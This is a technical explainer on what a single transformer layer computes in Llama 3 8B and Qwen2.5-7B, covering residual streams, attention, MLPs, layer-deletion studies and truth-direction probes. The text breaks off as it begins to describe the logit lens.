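# What a single transformer layer computes in open-weight models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-7B

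## The parts of one layer and what would count as explaining it

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They generate text by predicting one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The layers usually share one design but have different weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After the last layer, the model converts each vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. These scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

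Meta released the weights of Llama 3 8B on April 18, 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen team released those of Qwen2.5-7B that September. Anyone with a suitable computer can run either model and record every number that a layer produces. The attempt to turn such numbers into an understandable account is called mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to working back from a compiled program to readable source code. Nobody has yet produced a complete account of even one layer of either model.

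Researchers still study these two models, although newer ones exist, because so many open models share their layer design. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for describing the Llama architecture. Some later families have moved away from this design. Qwen3.5, for example, has standard attention in only one layer out of four (*ArchSpace*, 2026).

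### The residual stream

One layer consists of an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, followed by an MLP sublayer (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Layer numbers start at 0, so Llama 3 8B runs from layer 0 to layer 31. If $x$ is the vector at one token position when it enters a layer, the layer computes

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}_1(x))$$

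$$x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}_2(x'))$$

and hands $x''$ to the next layer. Neither sublayer replaces the vector. Each computes an update from a normalized copy and adds the update to the original. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector the residual stream. At the end of Llama 3 8B it is the sum of the token's initial vector and 64 updates, two from each of 32 layers. Information that one sublayer adds therefore stays in the sum until a later one cancels it.

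The normalization step divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale $s$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = s \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With scales of 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13). So the sublayer receives the direction of the stream and almost no information about its length. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, derived this formula by removing the mean subtraction from an older one. Performance was comparable, and running time fell by 7% to 64% depending on the model.

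### The attention sublayer

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares the current position $t$ with every position $j$ up to and including it, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and adds up transformed vectors from those positions in these proportions. Write $\hat{x}$ for a normalized vector. For query head $h$, which uses key-value head $g$, the steps are

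$$q_t = W_Q^{h}\,\hat{x}_t, \qquad k_j = W_K^{g}\,\hat{x}_j, \qquad v_j = W_V^{g}\,\hat{x}_j$$

$$a_{tj} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le t}\left(\frac{(R_t q_t)^\top (R_j k_j)}{\sqrt{128}}\right)$$

$$o_t^{h} = W_O^{h} \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j$$

The query $q$, the key $k$ and the value $v$ are vectors of 128 numbers. A large dot product between query and key gives position $j$ a large weight. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The last line mixes the values in those proportions and maps the result back to the full width of the stream. Unlike Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B also adds a learned constant, or bias, to each query, key and value.

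The matrices $R_t$ and $R_j$ encode word order. They split the 128 coordinates into 64 pairs and rotate pair $i$, counting from 0, by an angle of $t\,\theta_i$ at position $t$, where $\theta_i = b^{-2i/128}$. The base $b$ is 500,000 in Llama 3 and 1,000,000 in Qwen2.5. In Llama 3 the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, while the slowest takes about 2.6 million tokens to complete a full circle. *CRoPE* (2026) explains that the method works because the product $R_t^\top R_j$ equals a single rotation by the difference $j - t$, so position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. All heads use the same rotations, as *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) notes, so if a head prefers near or distant tokens, that preference has to come from its own query and key weights.

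Both models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key-value head. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each key-value head. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven query heads share each one. Sharing saves memory during text generation but makes single heads harder to study, because all the heads in a group read the same 128-number value vector from each earlier token. They can differ only in how strongly they attend to each token and in how $W_O^h$ transforms the result.

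Most code concatenates the outputs of all heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own matrix and adding the results. A researcher can therefore remove or replace one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in the layer. Elhage and colleagues also separate two functions within a head. The query and key weights determine which tokens the head draws on, and the value and output weights determine what information it moves from them.

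### The MLP sublayer

After the attention update and a second normalization, the vector reaches the MLP. Nothing from other positions enters at this point. The MLP contains thousands of neurons, and neuron $i$ has three vectors of its own: a gate vector $g_i$, an up vector $u_i$ and a down vector $d_i$. Its activation $n_i$ and the output of the whole MLP are

$$n_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i^\top \hat{x}')\,(u_i^\top \hat{x}'), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(\hat{x}') = \sum_i n_i\, d_i$$

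with $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. This function leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed the combination as SwiGLU, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) counts PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it.

Suppose the dot product with the gate vector is 2 and the dot product with the up vector is 1.5. The activation is then 1.76 × 1.5, or about 2.6, and the neuron adds 2.6 times its down vector to the stream. If the gate value is −2 instead, the activation is only about −0.36. If the gate value is 2 and the up value is −1.5, the activation is about −2.6, and the neuron pushes the stream in the opposite direction. Because a neuron can have two opposite effects when its gate value is positive, a list of the texts on which it is "active" should separate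 positive from negative activations. Doubling both dot products also roughly quadruples the activation, because the two are multiplied. Sun and colleagues trace massive activations, the extreme values that an early MLP adds at a few tokens, to this property.

### Counting the weights

The sizes of Llama 3 8B come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For Qwen2.5-7B, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists the layers and heads and otherwise refers to the architecture of the previous generation, Qwen2. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) gives the remaining widths, and *Reviser* (2026) lists the same ones for Qwen2.5-7B itself. The weight counts below come from multiplying these sizes.

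| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 28 |
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 | 3,584 |
| Query heads / key-value heads | 32 / 8 | 28 / 4 |
| Neurons per MLP | 14,336 | 18,944 |
| Query weights per layer | 16.78 million | 12.85 million |
| Key and value weights | 8.39 million | 3.67 million |
| Attention output weights | 16.78 million | 12.85 million |
| Gate, up and down weights | 176.16 million | 203.69 million |
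| Normalization scales and biases | 8,192 | 11,776 |
| Total per layer | 218.11 million | 233.06 million |
| Share in the MLP | 80.8% | 87.4% |

The MLP in each Llama 3 8B layer has 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 weights. The key matrix is 4,096 × 1,024, narrower than the query matrix, because it produces keys for only 8 heads of 128 numbers each. Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers of 233.06 million weights each total 6.53 billion, which matches the count without token embeddings on its model card. The 32 layers of Llama 3 8B total 6.98 billion weights, and nearly all of the model's remaining billion are in the two tables that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to logits.

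The MLP holds more than four fifths of the parameters in each layer of these two models, as the last row of the table shows. This makes a layer harder to explain, because Elhage and colleagues got their clearest results on small models without MLPs and, by their own account, made much less progress on MLPs than on attention.

### Why access to the weights is not an explanation

Given the weights, the equations above predict a layer's output for every possible input, up to rounding. But they don't describe what the layer does in terms a person could use, such as "this layer adds the home country of the person just mentioned". Three properties of the trained network make such descriptions hard to derive from the weights.

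Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties of the text. One neuron might respond to both legal citations and Korean place names. A label that fits the ten examples that activate a neuron most strongly can therefore be wrong most of the time the neuron is active.

Conversely, one feature, a property of the input that the model represents, may be spread over many neurons, none of which is reliable alone. A common explanation for both findings is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. For example, a space with two coordinates can store three features in directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the dot product with its own direction is 1 and the dot products with the other two are −0.5. A threshold at zero removes the false readings, so the three features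 can be stored without error if only one is present at a time. If the first two occur together, however, the sum is (0.5, 0.87), and its dot product with each of their directions is 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works as long as features rarely coincide. Its drawback is that the second coordinate is positive for one feature and negative for another, so it doesn't represent either feature on its own.

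Far more neurons write to the stream than it has coordinates, which pushes features to share space in this way. Before layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, 16 MLPs with 229,376 neurons in total have added their outputs to a stream of 4,096 coordinates, or 56 neurons per coordinate. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are wider substitutes, trained so that few units are active at once, that researchers use to try to separate the features.

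A layer is also hard to explain on its own because what it writes to the stream affects the prediction only through the later components that read it. A neuron writes a multiple of its down vector. Elhage and colleagues describe the connections between layers as virtual weights, the product of one layer's output weights and another's input weights. For a neuron in layer 10 and a neuron in layer 20, the dot product of the first one's down vector and the second one's gate vector measures how strongly the first can open the gate of the second. Between two MLPs of Llama 3 8B there are about 206 million such products, not counting those that involve up vectors or attention heads. These measures are approximate because the normalization before each sublayer rescales the stream, so the same update contributes a tenth as much to the sublayer's input when the stream vector is ten times as long. Elhage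 and colleagues also found hints that some neurons and heads delete what earlier layers wrote by reading a direction and adding its negative, so an update that looks important where a layer writes it may be gone a few layers later.

### Four questions about a layer

Explaining a layer is easier if we split the task into four questions, which need different evidence. Our example is the vector at the token "Tower" after layer 15, given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

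One question is what information the vector contains after layer 15. It may be possible to recover the city, Paris, from its 4,096 numbers, but that would not show that layer 15 added this information. Each layer adds to the stream, so most of what was in the vector before layer 15 is still in it afterwards. Comparing the result with what can be recovered from the layer's input is therefore as important as the result itself.

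A vector of this size contains a great deal of information that the model does not use for its next prediction. For example, the spelling of "Tower" may well also be recoverable from the vector, but it does not help the model name the city. To establish that the model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information inside the model and observe whether the answer changes with it.

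The hardest of the four questions is how the weights compute the output from the input, and many studies stop before reaching it. An experiment might show that the model's answer depends on the MLP of layer 15 without showing which of its 14,336 neurons matter, what their gate and up vectors respond to, or why the sum of their down vectors favours Paris over Rome.

An account of a layer can be judged by the share of inputs on which it holds. The layer runs on every token of every text, including program code and cooking recipes, so an account that is exact for a hundred prompts about landmarks covers a very small part of what the layer does. Even for landmarks, the account may fail when the wording changes. A study that selected its prompts because the model answered them correctly has also narrowed the range of inputs it tests.

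Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Claims about what a layer "does" often rest on evidence for only the first or the second.

### Probing, attribution and patching

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. The simplest kind computes $p = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$, where $x$ is the activation vector, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $p$ is the estimated probability that, for example, the sentence is in the past tense. The researcher runs the language model on labelled sentences, stores the vectors, fits $w$ and $b$ on some of them and measures accuracy on the rest. High accuracy is evidence that the information is present in a form that a simple formula can extract. It does not show whether the language model uses that information, because the model plays no part after the vectors have been stored.

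Attribution estimates how much each component contributed to an output. The researcher chooses a number $m$ to explain, often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and computes its gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes when the activation $a$ of a component changes slightly. For two prompts that give the component different activations, a common estimate of its effect is

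$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The estimate takes little compute, because a single backward pass yields the gradients for all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3 8B. But it assumes that the rate stays constant over the whole change.

Activation patching makes the change and measures the effect. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, such as one about the Eiffel Tower, and stores an activation. The researcher then runs the model on a prompt about the Colosseum, copies the stored activation into the same place, and lets all later layers compute as usual. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the activation carried something that the model uses. A related intervention, ablation, sets a component's output to zero or to its average. Each patching run measures the effect of one replacement in one context, so testing all neurons one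 at a time would take 458,752 runs for a single pair of prompts.

An invented example shows how the three can disagree. A neuron has an activation of 0.5 on one prompt and 2.0 on another, and the gradient of the output at 0.5 is 0.3. Attribution predicts a change of (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45. Patching the value 2.0 into the first run raises the output by only 0.2, because a later component multiplies the activation by 0.3 but saturates, so its output never exceeds 0.35. The output therefore goes from 0.15 to 0.35, not to the 0.60 that attribution predicts.

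Attribution fails differently in the opposite comparison, from 2.0 back to 0.5. The curve is flat at 2.0, so the gradient is zero and attribution predicts no change in the output, but patching lowers the output by 0.2. A probe that reads this neuron with a threshold of 1.25 would separate the two prompts perfectly in either direction. It would do so even if the later component saturated at 0.1, where switching the neuron between these two values would not change the output.

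## Removing, skipping or swapping a layer

The simplest way to measure what a layer contributes is to run the model without it. The residual stream makes this easy, because the vector that would have entered the layer passes unchanged to the next one. Researchers also swap two neighbouring layers, so that both still run but in reverse order. They then compare the altered model with the original on loss, benchmark accuracy, or how often the two predict the same next token.

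### Damage at different depths

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn and swapped each adjacent pair in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, two older families with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Except when the change involved the first or last layers, the models' top prediction for the next token retained 72% to 95% of its original accuracy without retraining. Deleting layer 0 made every model spread its probability over a great many tokens, and swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting.

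Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, ran these tests on Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same layer design as Llama 3 8B, and on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Garcia measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. Llama's normal perplexity of 8.31 corresponds to a typical probability of 12% for the correct token. Deleting layer 11 raised the perplexity to 9.07 and lowered that probability to 11%.

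| Model | Layers deleted | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10, 11, 25 | 28.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24, 25, 26 | 40.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14, 19, 22 (random) | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2, 3, 5 | 489.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 11.2% |
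| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 73.9% |

The text sample is small, so differences of a few percentage points between sets of layers mean little, but the gap between early and middle layers is much larger.

The residual stream explains most of the tolerance in the middle. Write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the updates that two consecutive layers compute. Together they turn $x$ into

$$x + g_1(x) + g_2\big(x + g_1(x)\big)$$

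If $g_1(x)$ is small compared with $x$, the second layer receives almost the same vector whether or not the first one has run, and its update hardly changes. Deleting the first layer then removes one update and leaves the others nearly intact. Swapping the two layers changes the result even less, because the sum still includes both updates.

A swap that barely changes the output therefore shows that the two layers work almost independently of each other, but not that either is superfluous. In Llama-3.1-8B, Garcia found that swapping layers 25 and 26 changed the output less than any other adjacent swap, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of 0.001. Yet deleting layers 24, 25 and 26 did as much damage as deleting three layers chosen at random.

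Layer 0 is the only layer whose input comes straight from the embedding table, and during training every later layer received only vectors that layer 0 had already changed. Lad and colleagues treat it as an extension of the embedding. The layers just after it can be almost as important. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the weights of one layer at a time to zero in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing layer 1 in Qwen, or either layer 0 or layer 1 in Llama, left the model unable to produce coherent text. Removing an early MLP alone caused complete failure, while removing attention there did less harm. One likely reason is that an early MLP creates the massive activations that attention sinks depend on.

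Deleting several layers together raises perplexity more than the effects of deleting each one alone would predict. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that deleting only layer 5, 13 or 15 raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% or 5.4%, respectively. Deleting all three raised it by 22.3%, compared with the 18.0% obtained by multiplying the three effects as if they were independent.

In 2024, several groups used such results to make models smaller. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) notes that Gromov and colleagues removed half the layers of a network with little loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but a larger loss on mathematics. ShortGPT, also from 2024, removes the layers that change the direction of the residual stream least. Garcia's version of this rule selected layers 2, 3 and 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, and removing them raised perplexity to almost six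 times its normal value. So a layer can change the stream's direction only slightly and still add something that later layers depend on.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues explain the pattern with four stages of processing. In the first, detokenization, early layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. These layers attend mostly to nearby tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, they found an attention head in layer 2 that moves information from the earlier pieces of a word such as "shenanigans" to its last piece.

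The second stage, feature engineering, extends to about the middle of the model. Its layers build up properties such as which sense of "bank" a sentence uses. A probe for word sense is most accurate on middle layers, but the logit lens shows that the model's prediction is still vague at that depth. The logit lens applies the final normalization and output table to the stream after an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last.

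Around the middle of the model, the logit lens output starts to favour particular tokens. Lad and colleagues call this third stage prediction ensembling, because many neurons contribute to the same prediction. Neurons whose down vectors raise the logits of a small set of tokens first appear here, and their share peaks at about 85% of the model's depth. In the last stage, residual sharpening, neurons that lower the logits of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them. When the researchers tested this by running blocks of five layers twice, repeating blocks from the second half made the final prediction more confident than normal, as expected if these layers sharpen it.

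The stages describe averages over many tokens. Lad and colleagues write that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages may occur in one layer, and that individual tokens may be processed differently. Some of their measurements include small Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models, but none include a Llama or Qwen model above 3 billion parameters. Even if the stages also apply to Llama 3 8B, we could not tell what layer 15 adds to the vector at "Tower" from its position near the boundary between the second and third stages.

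### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

If the second half of a model mainly turns existing features into a prediction, its layers should depend little on one another. Csordás and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 by skipping a layer $s$ and measuring how much the update of each later layer $l$ changed:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

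Here $h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$ in the normal run, and $\bar h_l$ is the same vector in the run with the skip. A value of 0 means the later layer writes the same update as in the normal run, and a value of 1 means the change is as large as the original update.

On ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on the updates of later layers, but it changed the final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. This can happen because each layer's update is also added directly to the sum from which the output is computed. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier positions had almost no effect on later tokens, except for some layers at the very top, and Llama 3.1 8B behaved in much the same way. The second half therefore seems to refine the prediction for the current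 token, and later tokens seem to reuse little of its output.

Csordás and colleagues did not find that models use more layers on harder problems, whether they compared difficulty levels in a mathematics benchmark or questions that require more steps of reasoning. They conclude that the models use about half their layers for fine adjustments, which is more debatable than the measurements. They used 20 examples per level and an average over depth, which could miss a computation that uses only two or three layers. A layer that no later layer builds on may also still make an adjustment that determines the answer.

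*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the study to Qwen2.5 and defined "effective depth" in three ways. One is the layer where the updates, on average, stop opposing the residual stream and start reinforcing it. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this was layer 17 for everyday sentence completion, layer 20 for GSM8K and layer 18 for competition mathematics, so the hardest task didn't use the most depth. Models trained to produce long chains of reasoning showed no increase in effective depth either.

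But the other two definitions, both based on the logit lens, put the transition at layers 25 and 26. Depending on the definition, the main computation takes up either 64% to 75% of the model's layers or 93% to 96%. The higher figures leave only one or two layers for refinement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the second half is underused. Hu and colleagues still conclude that models underuse their depth, although they acknowledge that the logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable.

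### Exceptions to a smooth order

In the table above, deleting layer 6 of Qwen3-8B does nearly eight times as much damage as deleting layer 7, although neighbouring layers would have similar roles if those roles changed gradually with depth. Qwen3-32B also departs from this gradual pattern. Csordás and colleagues found that its early layers seem not to build on each other's results from previous tokens, and that the model starts to combine this information only around layer 40.

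Another exception comes from an informal forum post about larger models, which describes probes trained to read relations between two items, such as whether an animal would eat a certain food, and four-item analogies. In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, properties of single items were clearest in layers 2 to 7, relations in layers 8 to 12 and analogies in layers 10 to 15, which fits a simple hierarchy. In two 80-layer models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B, the readability of both relations and analogies peaked around layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33. A DeepSeek model did not show the double peak. The result is not peer reviewed and rests only on probes. Still, it is a reason not to use relative depth alone to predict where a stage found in a small model will occur in a large one.

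### Why a removable layer may still matter

Average loss can't distinguish a layer that contributes a little everywhere from one that is indispensable for a rare skill. Deleting layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, for example, raises perplexity by 2.5%, which corresponds to an increase of about 0.025 in average loss. The average would rise by the same amount if only one token in 200 depended on the layer and the loss on that token rose by 5 (5/200 = 0.025). The probability of the right token there would then fall by a factor of about 150.

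Arithmetic seems to depend heavily on a few layers. Nepal and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 60% to 80% when they removed layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B or certain layers of Llama-3.1-8B, mainly 15 and 18. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, removing a layer lowered accuracy by at most 10% to 30%. The same layers were critical in the base models and in versions with three kinds of further training.

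In one problem, a person reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model must work out how long she needs for 120 pages. Without layer 23, Qwen still planned the solution correctly and wrote fluent sentences, but it computed 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama computed 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5, and later 480/60 as 96 instead of 8.

Written solutions are vulnerable partly because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without an error about 60% of the time. To exclude this effect, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for results such as (7 + 5) − 6 and scored only the first token of the answer. Accuracy still dropped sharply when they removed layers near the middle, so the removal impaired the arithmetic itself. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,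 removing layer 23 also produced many more unbalanced parentheses in program code. News summaries remained largely stable.

Retraining a model after removing layers restores only part of the lost accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues removed several layers from each model and then trained all remaining weights on solutions that the intact model had written. Retraining raised accuracy on GSM8K from 0.9% to 51.5% in Llama and from 2.1% to 65.2% in Qwen, compared with 79.3% and 89.4% for the intact models. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing very few layers can destroy the benefit of longer reasoning while results on knowledge tasks stay stable.

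The effect of removing a layer also depends on the form of the test. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), deleting early layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions by at most 6 percentage points, and middle layers mattered as well. Choosing among given answers apparently depends less on exact calculation than writing out a solution does.

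Deletion can also understate a component's contribution because other components change their output in response. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described how another layer compensates when one attention layer is ablated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text and found the same effect in several model families. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes it overcorrected. They traced part of the repair to the final normalization and part to small groups of neurons.

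The word "repair" suggests a backup that switches on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating units are active all along. They asked four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whether statements were true or false. In Llama, a single neuron in layer 18 accounted for about half of the difference between the "true" and "false" logits. The researchers then varied the neuron's signal in steps and measured the contribution $E$ of later units to the correct verdict. Within the normal range of activations, it followed a straight line:

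$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for the signal of the opposite statement. The constant "own" is the unit's contribution when the signal is neutral. These units responded in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup would stay at its resting value until the signal fell below some threshold. Of 81 units across the four models, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope counteracts the signal in the intact model, and does so less as the signal weakens.

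In a hypothetical example, a layer adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.8. Deleting the layer removes both effects, so the logit falls by 1.2 rather than 2.0. Later layers seem to have repaired 0.8 of the loss, although no new component has become active. Ahmad and colleagues tested this explanation mainly on true-or-false questions, using units chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. It is still unclear how much of a model's tolerance to losing a whole layer this explains.

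## What probes can read from a layer's output

Probes are used to examine what the vector at "Tower" contains after layer 15 has run, whereas deleting the layer shows only how much an answer depends on it. Probes also need little computing power. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) stored Llama 3 8B's activations for about 45,000 statements in under two hours on one graphics card.

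### Training a probe on one layer

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their simplest dataset has 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. For each sentence, they stored the residual stream at the final full stop, where attention can gather information from the whole sentence. They trained on 1,116 sentences and tested on the other 478.

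At each layer they subtracted the average training vector $\mu$ and fitted a weight vector $w$ by minimizing the logistic, or cross-entropy, loss

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big], \qquad p_i = \sigma\big(w^\top (x_i-\mu)\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. A true sentence adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe assigns it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe assigns it 0.1. For numerical properties such as a year or a latitude, researchers usually use ridge regression, which minimizes $\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i - b)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. The last term penalizes large weights. The same method can find values arranged in a circle, such as the days of the week, when the targets are a sine and a cosine.

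The test sentences are essential because the probe has 4,096 weights and only 1,116 training examples, so it could fit almost any labelling of the training sentences, including a random one.

Poulis and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a completely reversed ranking gives 0. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold between "true" and "false". Repeating the procedure at all 32 layers shows how probe performance changes with depth.

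### True and false statements in Llama 3

For the city sentences, the probe's AUROC is nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. It rises much later for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and for statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. At layer 25, the AUROC for these counting statements reached only 0.82.

The early success on city sentences did not carry over to negated ones. When Poulis and colleagues applied the same probes to sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked false sentences above true ones almost every time. Probes from the middle layers separated true from false in both affirmative and negated sentences.

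An equation from Bürger and colleagues helps to explain this reversal. They approximated the activation for a statement as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for true and −1 for false statements, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of sentence, while $t_P$ reverses when the sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't separate the two, so it learns roughly $t_G + t_P$. But true and false negated sentences differ along $t_G - t_P$, and

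$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

If $t_P$ is the longer vector, the result is negative and the probe ranks false negated sentences above true ones. Poulis and colleagues found that $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, compared with about 10% for $t_G$. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers $t_G$ dominated. Probes on early layers may only detect that a city and a country belong together, which matches truth only when the sentence isn't negated.

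Bürger and colleagues therefore trained on both kinds of sentence. They used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Logistic regression reached 94.6% accuracy on topics left out of training. They also tested it on 104 clear-cut lies and truthful replies that the model gave in role-plays, for example as an estate agent selling a house with termites. Its accuracy fell to 79% on these replies, while their own classifier, which uses $t_G$, reached 93.8%. The test is small, but it shows that two probes with equal scores on simple statements can differ greatly on less familiar text.

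The truth direction a probe finds depends on the prompt format as well as the layer. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the probe directions in some layers were almost perpendicular to those found without the question.

### Middle layers and the shape of the curve

Probes often work best on layers well before the last. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean, Arefin and colleagues tested each layer's output on 32 text tasks, including classification and clustering. The best layer was often near the middle, and its average absolute improvement over the last layer ranged from 2% to 16%. Much of this evidence comes from small or modified models. For example, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports a similar test on Pythia 410M, Mamba 130M and LLM2Vec, a family of retrained models that includes versions of Llama 3 with bidirectional attention.

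One explanation is that the last layers specialize in predicting the next token. Skean and colleagues found support for this in image models. Most improved up to the last layer, but AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, peaked in the middle.

Accuracy on such a curve can rise from 80% after layer 14 to 92% after layer 15 even if layer 15 adds no information about the property, because the layer may only remove interference. Suppose the probe reads a coordinate that contains $y + n$, where $y$ is the property and $n$ is unrelated interference. If layer 15 adds $-n$, the probe becomes perfect, although the layer's update contains no information about $y$.

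A layer can also make information easier to read without adding any. Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random, and a linear probe has to predict their product. The probe can do no better than chance, even though the two coordinates determine the answer. If an MLP neuron writes the product to the stream, the probe's accuracy rises to 100%. An attention head that copies the product from an earlier token has the same effect, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show whether the layer calculated the product or copied it.

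Layers can also change what a probe reads without changing the height of the curve. On the city sentences, the curve barely changes between adjacent layers from layer 5 onwards, yet over these layers the probe goes from ranking negated sentences backwards to ranking them correctly.

A better comparison trains one probe on the layer's input and another on the input and output joined together (8,192 numbers in Llama 3 8B). This shows whether the output makes anything readable that the input did not. It can detect a gain even if the layer makes the property readable in some sentences and unreadable in others, a case where subtraction would show no change. In the interference example, however, the joint probe would also do better than the input probe. A separate probe on the layer's update would stay at chance, showing that the layer wrote nothing about $y$.

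### Reading a layer as a word prediction

The logit lens needs no labels or training, because it uses the model's own output weights:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}_{\text{final}}(x_\ell)$$

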